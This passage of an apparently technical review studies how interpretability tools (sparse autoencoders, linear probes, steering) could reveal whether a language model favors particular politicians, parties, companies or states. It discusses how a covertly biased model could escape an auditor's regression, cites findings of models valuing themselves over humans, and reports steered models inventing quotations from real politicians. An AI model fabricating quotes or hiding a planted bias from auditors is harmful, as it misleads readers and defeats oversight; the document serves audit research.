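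The team then took 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods each, and compared the presence of a feature with the word's frequency in text. In all four categories, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at about the same frequency, slightly below one over the number of live features. A feature was live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. From the shares of live features that the team reports, the thresholds come out as follows:

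| Dictionary | Live features | Frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million entries | about 1 million | about once per million tokens |
| 4 million entries | about 2.7 million | about once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million entries | about 12 million | about once per 12 million tokens |

The training objective may explain this. It averages the reconstruction error over all tokens. If a concept appears on a share $p$ of tokens and its own feature would reduce the error on each by $\Delta$, the feature lowers the average error by only $p\,\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is similar for all concepts, a dictionary with room for $N$ features will cover the $N$ most frequent concepts. Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law is involved, under which the $n$th most common concept has a frequency of roughly $c/n$ for some constant $c$. The rarest concept with its own feature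 would then have a frequency of about $c/N$, which matches the pattern they found if $c$ is a little below 1.

A person's name that appears once per billion tokens is about 80 times too rare to have an even chance of a feature in the largest dictionary, which has 12 million live features. An even chance would require about a billion live features. If only 35 percent of entries stayed live, as in the largest dictionary, a dictionary that size would need nearly 3 billion entries in total. The text needed to train the SAE would also grow in proportion to the number of features.

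A person whose name appears about once per billion tokens is not necessarily obscure to the model. The name would appear about 2,000 times in 2 trillion tokens of training text, the amount used to train OLMo. But a feature that responded only to this person would have about a 1 percent chance of being active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a test that counts a feature as live only if it activates in such a sample would almost always label it dead.

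SAEs have the same difficulty with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on bird photographs had no dedicated feature for purple underparts, because very few of the birds had them. That result depends on how often the concept appeared in the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate this from how often a concept appeared in the language model's training data, because they trained their SAEs on similar text.

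### What fills the gap

Morand and colleagues found that models often fail to write out a rare name from the activation at its last token, even when they can do so for a common name of the same length. When the models failed, they usually wrote something close in meaning to the right name. This suggests that the activation at a rare name represents the kind of thing named more reliably than its exact identity.

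A model can also use the name itself as a clue. Mallen and colleagues found that models' accuracy on who directed a film rose steadily with the film's popularity, while their accuracy on which country a place is in was high at every level of popularity. They infer that models often guess from the name. For example, a model could guess that a village called Nowa Wieś is in Poland without having read about it. For questions with few plausible answers, models tend to give the most common one, such as red for a color. A direct test, which Mallen and colleagues did not run, would ask for the nationality of invented people with Polish, Nigerian or Korean names, since any consistent answer could come only from the name.

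A model can often guess a plausible field for an unfamiliar computer scientist, so in the questions about researchers, Li accepts an answer only if it includes a real paper, system, institution or co-author as evidence. Li also left out machine learning researchers because their field is too easy to predict.

A model may also combine general facts with invented details. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly described Hackergame as a hacking contest run by a Chinese university, but it made up the names of the challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges.

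Finally, a model could represent a rare person as a combination of common properties. Templeton and colleagues illustrate the idea with New York City, which a model could identify by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for New York State. They did not test this. The closest evidence is Arora and colleagues' work on Llama, where the neurons that led from Dallas to Austin seemed to respond to Houston and other places in Texas. But Dallas is not rare, and no experiment here has shown a model representing an obscure person this way. Researchers could test the idea by switching off the general features one at a time at an obscure person's name and checking which facts the model can no longer recall.

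It is hard to tell how much of what a model writes about obscure subjects is invented. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by GPT-5-mini, checked articles on subjects that Wikipedia does not cover. Where there was usable evidence on the web, 57.6 percent of the claims were true, 0.6 percent were false and 41.8 percent could not be verified. *LLMpedia* attributes these unverifiable claims to gaps in the evidence, not to hallucination. But invented details about an obscure person would also fall into this group, because no source would contradict them.

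### Searching for an obscure entity

If someone trained a model to favor a little-known official, an auditor with an SAE might find no feature specific to that person. The strongest features at the name could be general ones, for local politics or for surnames from a certain country. The model probably has no neuron for the official either, since it has too few to give every person one. The lack of a specific feature or neuron is therefore no evidence that the model treats the official like anyone else. The auditor would do better to average the activation at the name over many contexts and subtract the average for similar officials.

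The officials being compared have to be about equally common in the training text. Otherwise a senator for whom the model has a clear feature, accurate facts and a well-defined party direction will look special next to a mayor for whom it has none of these, when the only difference is how much people have written about them. Tests of a model's preferences need the same control. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models lean toward the better-known option in multiple-choice questions, so a model that keeps picking one politician over another may only be picking the more famous one.

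Page views are the easiest way to match people, but they measure fame, not how often the training text connects a person with a given fact. Kandpal and colleagues and Merullo and colleagues found that the frequency of such connections predicts more than the frequency of either name. Li noticed that two researchers with similar citation counts can get entirely different responses, apparently because one is known for influential work and the other for many minor papers. Where the training data are public, an auditor can count how often each politician's name occurs with the relevant party, office or policy. If the model represents a little-known mayor as distinctly as a president, the case would deserve a closer look, because frequency could not explain it.

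## Sentiment and political leaning attached to politicians, parties and countries

A model may represent a senator more distinctly than a mayor because the senator is more famous. An auditor also needs to know whether the model favors the senator, but several other kinds of information in the activations can be mistaken for favor.

Suppose a conservative columnist writes an admiring article about Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. A model that reads it could represent four separate things:

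- the tone of the text about Sanders, which is positive
- Sanders's own ideology, which is left-wing
- the viewpoint of the writer, which is conservative
- the model's own preference, meaning whether it consistently picks outcomes that are good for Sanders

The article gives no evidence about the model's preference. The article is also unusual, because most people who write admiringly about Sanders are on the left. In typical text, tone, ideology and viewpoint vary together, so a direction that researchers find using such text could track any of them.

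### A direction for positive and negative tone

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave small GPT-2 and Pythia models movie reviews built from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." The simplest of their five methods for finding a sentiment direction subtracts the average activation at negative adjectives from the average at positive ones. All five gave similar directions in GPT-2 small, with cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 between them, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random direction.

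The direction also mattered for classifying real movie reviews. The team took reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly and reran them with the direction removed from the model's activations at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

To find out where a model stores sentiment connected with a person, they wrote short stories about two people. In one, John loves parties and Mark hates them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with "John feels very". The model should prefer "excited" to "nervous". Attention heads in Pythia-2.8B read mainly from the comma after the clause about John, and wrote the result to the later mention of John's name and to "feels". The team then replaced parts of the clause with their counterparts from a story in which the tastes are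 reversed, and measured how far the preference for the right word shrank:

| Replaced part | Change in the preference |
|---|---|
| The clause and its comma | −75% |
| The clause without its comma | −38% |
| The comma alone | −37% |

The comma has no sentiment of its own, yet it mattered as much as the words that do. Adding irrelevant text after each person's sentence made the period at the end more important. With no extra text, replacing the period had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the words before it, and with 22 extra tokens it had 1.15 times the effect. An auditor who reads only the activation at the first mention of a politician will therefore miss whatever the text adds afterward. The activations to read are those at the end of the sentence and at the next mention of the name.

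These stories concern John's feelings about parties, not anyone's opinion of John. In the reviews, the text's tone and the writer's opinion are the same thing. So the experiments show a direction for tone, but they cannot separate an article's hostility toward a politician from hostility shown by the politician. Tigges and colleagues also suspect that their direction combines several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of texts that describe the same event with opposite sentiment to test whether the difference between them depends on how the sentiment is used. That design would suit studies of politicians because it changes the tone and keeps the subject fixed.

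### Where a politician stands

The standard measure of American lawmakers' ideology, DW-NOMINATE, uses their votes to place them on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), with lawmakers who vote together close to one another. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested whether models represent this scale. They asked three models with 7 billion parameters for a statement by each of 552 politicians (the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress). They started the model's reply with "In 2019, [name] said that" and recorded the output of every attention head at that point. Then they trained a linear probe on each head's output to predict the politician's score.

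The rank correlation between the predicted and true order of the lawmakers reached 0.85 for the best attention heads in Llama-2 and Mistral, and 0.86 in Vicuna. Averaging the 32 best heads raised these figures to between 0.86 and 0.89. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15. Small neural networks did no better than linear probes overall.

These correlations are high, but a probe needs surprisingly little information to reach them. In recent Congresses, almost every Democrat scores to the left of almost every Republican. If a share $p$ of lawmakers belongs to one party and the parties don't overlap, a probe that gives all members of a party the same score reaches a rank correlation of

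$$\rho = \sqrt{3\,p\,(1-p)}$$

With two parties of equal size, party membership alone has a rank correlation of 0.87 with political leaning. A probe that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each at random would reach 0.75. A score of 0.85 from such a probe implies a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. Barenholtz's test for places looks only at the order within each country. The same test within each party would show how much these probes detect beyond party membership.

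Kim and colleagues have better evidence that the probes detect more than memorized voting scores. They applied the probes, without further training, to 400 news outlets and compared the predictions with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts judge each outlet's slant. The correlations were 0.80 for Llama-2, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna.

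The setup still mixes a politician's ideology with a writer's viewpoint, because the model is about to write in the lawmaker's voice. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) separates the two with a control that asks the model only to spell the lawmaker's name backwards. The table shows the correlation for the best head.

| Names and task | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
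|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2019–2021, write a statement | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Same names, spell them backwards | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004, write a statement | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Much of the signal is present even when the task has nothing to do with politics, so a model apparently represents a politician's leaning when it reads the name, as it does with a city's latitude. The control scores are close to the 0.75 that separating the parties would give. These scores don't show whether the model recognizes each lawmaker or guesses from the name, since first names and surnames hint at gender and ethnicity, which correlate with party. Running the same test on invented names would help tell these apart.

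The signal can be much weaker for less famous politicians, as the result for the European Parliament shows. Probes did well on American lawmakers from the same years, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data does not explain the weaker result. Nourji suspects that English training text mentions the 695 European members less often. The heads that predicted best for one legislature also tended to predict best for the other.

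Models also show knowledge of ideology in what they write. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) used a language model to score the ideology of US senators. These scores predicted how people perceive the senators better than DW-NOMINATE, which is based on voting records, so a model picks up a senator's reputation as well as their votes. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026), four OpenAI models estimated how each of 3,880 Czech survey respondents had voted in 2021, using facts such as age, region and income. Added together, the estimates came close to the official result, though knowing who supports a party does not mean that a model supports it.

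A single left–right scale can also hide an entity's mix of left-wing and right-wing positions. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give the example of France's National Front, a far-right party with left-leaning economic policies. They built separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions from about 10,000 statements and tested them in eight open models. In Llama-3-8B, right-leaning statements about markets overlapped with left-leaning statements about civil liberty. A probe trained on American parties could therefore place a foreign party with mixed positions in the middle of the scale.

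### Steering the viewpoint

Kim and colleagues also used the probes to change what the models write. While a model wrote an essay, they replaced the output $x$ of each of the most predictive heads with

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the probe's weights, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). They collected 1,134 essays on nine issues, including abortion and gun control, and had GPT-4o rate their slant after checking that its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters. The correlation between $\alpha$ and the slant was 0.61 for Llama-2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Without steering, all three models wrote essays that leaned liberal on average.

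This steering changes the viewpoint from which the model writes. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) tested whether similar steering also changes other political behavior. One task was to judge whether 240 policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Steering Llama-2-7B to the left made it label most of the statements conservative, and steering it to the right made it label most of them liberal, like a reader who sees everyone else as more extreme in the other direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was reversed at most settings.

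Steering had only limited effects when Zhang asked how a liberal or a conservative would vote between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. He concludes that models encode ideology in several partly separate forms. However, the question already specified the voter's politics, which left steering little room to change the answer. A question that left the voter's politics open would be a fairer test of whether the direction affects choices between candidates.

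### A direction from 190,491 tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a partisan direction using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023. When asked for the author's party, Llama-3.1-8B was right 64.4 percent of the time. Tam also trained a linear probe at each layer on the activation at the last token of each tweet. Tam measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one, where 0.5 is guessing.

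At layer 18 of 32, the probe's direction separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests the probe on tweets left out of its training. Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gave a direction with an AUC of only 0.715. Tam infers from this gap that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, but a single direction could also produce it. If some other property, such as a tweet's topic, varies a lot and differs slightly between the parties, it will skew the difference between the averages, while a trained probe learns to discount it.

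The paper describes no baseline that uses only a tweet's words. Tam suggests that the earliest layers, where the probe does little better than guessing, capture only surface cues. But in those layers, the activation at a tweet's last token holds little information about the earlier words, so the probe's poor score there doesn't show that a classifier using all the words would do badly. A word-count classifier might do well, since the parties use different slogans and discuss different subjects. The paper also describes no test on members of Congress whose tweets were left out of the probe's training data. With hundreds of tweets per member, the probe could partly be learning individual habits.

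The sparse autoencoder results in the same study support the suspicion that at least part of the direction reflects which subjects a party raises. Of the ten features with the largest influence on the party prediction at layer 18, five responded almost exclusively to tweets from one party. One of these responded to attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and its 30 strongest examples were all Republican tweets. Another responded to tweets about voting rights, and its 30 strongest examples were all Democratic tweets.

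More importantly for an auditor, the labels depend on who wrote each tweet. A Republican's praise of Trump and a Republican's attack on Biden get the same label, so training doesn't teach the probe to detect whether a tweet approves of the person it mentions. The probe measures the writer's viewpoint, so a high score at a politician's name would not show that the model attaches positive or negative sentiment to that politician.

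The steering experiments come closer to showing how the model evaluates politicians. Tam pushed the activations at layer 18 left or right, or removed their partisan component, while the model completed 150 prompts. Given "Bernie Sanders represents", the model continued with a neutral description of the senator from Vermont when the component was removed, called Sanders a champion of the working class when pushed left, and described him as representing the radical left when pushed right. The same model could produce either evaluation, depending on the viewpoint it was writing from.

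The model also invented quotations, usually attributed to real people on the matching political side. When pushed right, it completed "Medicare for All would" with a made-up quotation attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. When pushed left, it answered a prompt about repealing Obamacare with a warning attributed to the Democrat Harry Reid. So the direction connects viewpoints with the people who hold them.

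The results are uneven, though. On enlarging the Supreme Court, pushing the model to the left produced a warning against the idea, attributed to Barack Obama, while pushing it to the right produced a passage defending the idea as constitutional. With the component removed, the text often still leaned left or right. The experiments cover one model from 2024.

### When the model adopts a viewpoint

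If a model's evaluations depend on the viewpoint it writes from, the relation between "liberal" and "good" should change when a prompt gives the model a political identity. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Persona Perspectives*. They built a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis, each by averaging the activation differences within ten pairs of opposite words, and measured where 9,493 common words fall on both.

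Without a system prompt, words' positions on the two axes were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Telling the model to be a helpful AI assistant raised the correlation to 0.21. Telling it to respond as a liberal Democrat raised it to 0.75, with liberal words falling toward "good". Telling it to respond as a conservative Republican gave a correlation of 0.79 in the opposite direction, with conservative words falling toward "good".

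The change was similar across models. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the liberal and conservative versions of eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the differences between the versions had an average correlation of 0.84 from one model to another. They also trained static word embeddings on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between those two sets of embeddings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences in the language models, so a prompted persona rearranges concepts in roughly the way that partisan text does.

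The same team trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, using a model without a persona. When the model had a political persona, the probes gave politically slanted ratings of controversial statements. An auditor's approval probe trained under one system prompt could be just as unreliable under another. The study covers common words, not named politicians, but Tam's completions about Sanders suggest that names behave similarly.

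### What a model chooses

To study a model's own preference, researchers need to observe its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a model in which each outcome $x$ has a utility with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$:

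$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $P(x \succ y)$ is the probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the one with the higher mean 84 percent of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers, with fewer cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have coherent value systems, and find these values represented in the models' activations. They report cases in which models value themselves over humans or hold values opposed to those of specific individuals.

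Consistency is weak evidence about why a model chooses as it does. A model that always picked the more famous of two politicians, or the one newspapers praise more, would never produce a cycle. Option order can also distort the results. If a model picks "A" regardless of its content, asking in both orders makes it look indifferent between the options, although its answers don't depend on what the options say. The paper relies mainly on stated preferences, and Khan and colleagues warned in a 2025 study that the format of such questions strongly affects what researchers measure.

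A model's political leaning also varies with its role and the language used. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on bills as legislators, decide cases as Supreme Court justices and answer surveys as voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because their strong positions on different issues canceled out. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore describe a model's ideology as a pattern that depends on its role and instructions. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, found that larger models leaned further toward the libertarian left and that leanings differed significantly between languages.

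Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, went furthest in separating a model's preference from a description of what it chooses. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a set of 6,000 that included math problems, and fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues had. They then used a linear probe on the activations at the end of a task to predict its utility. The predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on new tasks, and at 0.83 and 0.87 on topics absent from the probe's training.

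Such a probe could succeed just by recognizing the type of task. As a baseline, the team trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that represents only a text's content. It did worse than the probes on the models' own activations, though not badly. The team then gave Gemma an evil persona to change the evaluation without changing the task. Without the persona, the probe scored responses to harmless requests 4.52 points higher than responses to harmful ones. With it, the probe scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher, while the baseline still scored the harmless ones higher. The reversal is fragile, though. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in Gemma, the gap only shrank toward zero.

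Adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other also changed which task Gemma chose. The chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1 to 99 percent, depending on the strength of the intervention. Random directions had no effect, and the same method did not work in Qwen.

Gilg and colleagues also applied the probe to clearly partisan opinion statements, with the model prompted to be a Democrat or a Republican. In Qwen, the side that scored higher changed with the persona. In Gemma, the gap between the two sides was large for the Democrat and close to zero for the Republican. Without a persona, the text encoder separated the two sides about as well as the probe did, so this test is weaker evidence of a preference than the one with the evil persona.

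None of the tasks asked a model to choose between people or states. The literature appears to have no probes for favorability toward a country or government, and work on the subject mostly examines what models write. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, for example, compare political bias on American and Chinese issues in two languages. Researchers could use the method of Gilg and colleagues to build such a probe. They could ask a model to choose between outcomes that benefit different countries, fit a utility for each country, train a probe on half of the countries and test it on the rest. The text-encoder baseline would be essential, because texts about rich democracies and texts about dictatorships differ in many ways besides the model's preference.

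### An ordinary spread, and a favored entity

In an ordinary model, then, politicians won't all sit at zero on an evaluative direction. American lawmakers line up by party, with some order within each party, and European ones do so less clearly. Admired and hated figures differ in the tone that texts about them carry. Many scores will shift or reverse when the model writes from another viewpoint, and the model's stated positions will vary with the topic, its role and the language of the prompt. Auditors therefore learn little from a single high score, and need to compare a politician's score with the one that ordinary causes predict. One simple version is a regression over many politicians,

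$$e_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t_i + \beta_2 f_i + \beta_3 p_i + r_i$$

where $e_i$ is the evaluation that a probe reads for politician $i$, $t_i$ is the average tone of public text about the politician, $f_i$ is fame, $p_i$ is ideology, and $r_i$ is what remains unexplained. A favored politician should have a large $r_i$. If the remainders for the 552 politicians in the study by Kim and colleagues followed a normal distribution, one or two would lie more than three standard deviations from zero by chance, so an outlier is a reason for further tests and not a finding.

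A positive sentiment score at a politician's name can come from praise in the training text or from favoritism by the model. A model that has read many admiring obituaries of a statesman will represent warm text about him, and may write warmly about him, without favoring him in its decisions. An auditor could tell these apart by testing decisions where reputation should not matter, such as ranking grant applications or complaints that are identical except for the name, and comparing the statesman with people the press praises equally. The auditor could also change the viewpoint, since a partisan figure's score should fall when the model writes as an opponent. A score that stays high needs explaining, though figures whom both parties admire would also keep high scores.

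Controlling for tone can hide deliberate bias. A developer who wanted a model to favor a politician could add thousands of flattering articles to its training data. If the auditor estimates $t_i$ from data that include those articles, the regression will attribute the politician's higher score to tone, and $r_i$ will be small. The auditor therefore has to estimate $t_i$ from text outside the developer's control, such as an independent news archive. A copy of the model from before the suspected training would be better, because the auditor could check whether the politician's score rose while the scores of similar politicians stayed the same.

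## How membership and ownership links are represented

If training has made a model favor a politician, company or state, the model may also favor the politician's party, the company's subsidiaries or the state's allies. To check this inside the model, an auditor has to know how the activations for a member relate to those for its group.

Most research on how models represent groups concerns kinds of things, such as dogs and mammals. Instagram is a part of Meta rather than a kind of Meta, but "company owned by Meta" is a kind, as are "Democrat" and "NATO member". A theory of kinds could therefore cover all three links, though it would not by itself explain how a direction for NATO members relates to the activation at the name "NATO".

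### A group as a shared vector

The most developed theory comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. It concerns a model's last step, where the model scores every token $y$ in its vocabulary by multiplying the final activation $\lambda(x)$ by a vector $\gamma(y)$ for that token:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

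The researchers first whiten the token vectors, shifting and stretching them so that they center on zero and vary equally in every direction. They transform the final activation to match, so the predictions stay the same. Let $g(y)$ be the whitened vector for token $y$.

A vector $\ell_w$ represents a group $w$, such as animals, if adding it to the final activation makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between one kind of animal and another. It must also leave unrelated concepts alone. Adding $\ell_w$ changes the log odds between two tokens by

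$$\Delta \log \frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)} = \ell_w^\top\big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)$$

"Dog" and "eagle" are both animals, so for this pair the change has to be zero. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector. With a suitable origin and length for the vector,

$$\ell_w^\top g(y) = \lVert \ell_w \rVert^2 \ \text{ if } y \text{ belongs to } w, \qquad \ell_w^\top g(y) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

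A group is then a flat region of the space, made up of all the points that lie equally far along its vector. Park and colleagues prove that a hierarchy produces right angles. If $z$, $z_0$ and $z_1$ are subgroups of $w$, then

$$\ell_w \perp (\ell_z - \ell_w), \qquad \ell_w \perp (\ell_{z_1} - \ell_{z_0})$$

The vector for birds is the vector for animals plus a perpendicular part, and the difference between the bird and mammal vectors is also perpendicular to the animal vector.

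In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis represents NATO membership and the vertical axis represents whatever else distinguishes countries. The vector for NATO members is (2, 0). The members France and Turkey are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the non-members Switzerland and Japan are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Adding the NATO vector to the final activation multiplies the odds of "France" against "Switzerland" by $e^4$, or about 55. It leaves the odds of "France" against "Turkey" unchanged, because the difference between those two countries' vectors, (0, 2), is at right angles to the NATO vector.

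### How much the right angles show

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B with 593 groups of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. They estimated each group's vector from 70 percent of its words. The projections of the remaining words onto the vector were close to the predicted value, and those of random words were close to zero.

Adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. The second figure averages over many word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for a typical reptile-mammal pair still shifted by a factor of about three in one direction or the other. The right angles therefore hold on average for groups, but only loosely for individual members.

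A critical post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the same geometry appears for arbitrary groups. Its explanation is that whitening pushes token vectors toward right angles with one another. Suppose six countries have vectors of length 1, all at right angles, and someone invents a league of France, Peru and Japan. Give the league the average of its members' vectors, $m = (F + P + J)/3$. Then

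$$m^\top F = m^\top m = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad m^\top(F - m) = 0, \qquad m^\top(F - P) = 0$$

The invented league passes both tests, although nothing connects its members. (The post adds the vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks the first relation, but the averaging follows from Park and colleagues' rule for a vector's length.)

A real model such as Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. They can come close because two random directions in that space have a typical cosine of about 0.02. The post reports the same pattern for groups of randomly chosen objects and for untrained token vectors.

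Park conceded in a reply that the original experiments lacked baselines, and described the ones his team had added. The team measured the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors, which the theory predicts to be zero. With a randomly chosen parent, the cosine was far from zero, as expected for unrelated vectors. If the child's and parent's vectors have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine is −0.71.

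This check doesn't catch the invented league because the league's vector contains its members' vectors. To remove that overlap, Park's team estimated each group's vector from a separate random 70 percent of its words. The right angles then remained for the real groups but disappeared when the words were shuffled among the groups. This result rebuts the claim that any grouping would produce right angles, but it doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

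Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that no such mechanism is needed. They found that the closer two words are in the WordNet tree, the more often they occur together, beyond what their separate frequencies predict. In their fitted curve for organisms, this excess falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step through the tree. They prove that when co-occurrence follows this pattern, the strongest components of the resulting static embeddings split the tree from the top down. In a small tree of organisms, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma 2B's token vectors followed the same order far better than shuffled ones did. Embeddings built from the fitted curve alone also reproduced the right angles that Park and colleagues reported.

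If members of a party often appear in the same articles, their vectors will share a direction even if the model never uses it to answer questions about membership. But the assumption that related things appear together in text fits politics less well than biology. Articles about a president often mention the president's main opponent, and articles about a war mention both sides. Co-occurrence could make the vectors of rivals similar as well as those of allies, so a direction that does separate parties or alliances would be harder to dismiss as a by-product of co-occurrence.

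### Tests on people, organizations and places

Park's method works only at the last layer and only for single tokens, which excludes most names. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) report the closest test on named entities in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They arranged people, organizations, places, organisms and research topics into trees, such as Japan within Eastern Asia within Asia, and kept only the links that the model got right in a multiple-choice test.

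They then fitted linear relational embeddings, one for each level of each tree, and ran them backwards to get a direction for each group. To predict a member's group, they took the group whose direction had the largest dot product with the activation at the member's name. To test whether the model uses the directions, they changed the activation $h$ at the name in every layer, from group $c$ to group $c'$:

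$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\lVert h\rVert\,(v_{c'} - v_c)$$

The edit counted as a success if the model then rated the new group as more likely than the old one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Domain | Example of a link | Group predicted correctly | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | New York Times Company, media company | 93% | 57% |
| People | Lionel Messi, soccer player | 89% | 65% |
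| Organisms | dolphin, cetacean | 72% | 57% |
| Places | Cairo, Egypt | 68% | 67% |

The team tested the maps on branches left out of training. For places, it trained them on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. An edit made the model call the baseball player Hank Aaron a soccer player, but the same kind of edit failed to make it call LeBron James a tennis player. In Qwen3 14B, edits worked for only 25 percent of people, though the groups were still easy to predict, so the directions may have less effect on that model's answers.

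A map trained on the tree from one domain often sorted the members of another domain's tree correctly, but edits made with it mostly failed. An auditor therefore could not rely on a membership direction learned from geography to change a company's owner in the model.

The groups in this study are types such as "athlete" and "media company", and each entity has exactly one parent. Political groups can overlap. France belongs to both NATO and the European Union, Turkey only to NATO, and Austria only to the European Union, so neither group contains the other.

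*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) allows concepts to overlap. It describes each concept by its projections onto a set of attribute directions, and counts one concept as part of another if the first scores strongly on the second's attributes. The method can also compute the overlap of two concepts, which for NATO and the European Union would include France. Its evidence comes from WordNet's hierarchy, not from alliances.

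The evidence on the links that matter most to an auditor is uneven:

- **Politicians and parties.** Probes for lawmakers' ideology, such as those of Kim and colleagues, separate American parties well. But they don't show that all Democrats share a vector in Park's sense, or that changing it would change only the party.
- **Companies and their chief executives or owners.** Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps almost never matched GPT-J's answers about chief executives, and edits made with them mostly failed. Geva and colleagues' prompts included ownership, but they measured many kinds of fact together.
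- **States and alliances.** The nearest evidence concerns countries and their regions. NATO stretches from Canada to Turkey, so a direction for a region can't stand in for one for the alliance.

None of the studies of hierarchy tests party membership, corporate ownership or alliances directly. Sakata and colleagues' method would suit all three, if researchers matched members and non-members for fame and region. For NATO, they could train on half of the members and test whether the resulting direction distinguishes the other half from equally prominent European states outside the alliance.

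### What sparse autoencoders do to groups

Two effects make it hard for an auditor to find an SAE feature for "member of party X" and list the names on which it is active.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million entries, two in the one with 4 million, and eleven in the one with 34 million. A political party's feature might likewise split into features for its senators, governors and 1960s leaders. This is a minor problem, since someone looking at all the features can still recognize what each one covers.

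Feature absorption is worse because it leaves a gap that is easy to miss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that was active on words starting with S but not on "short", although the model knew the word's first letter. Instead, a feature for the word "short" carried some of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with that direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the direction. When the researchers removed that component from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer affected the model's answer about the first letter.

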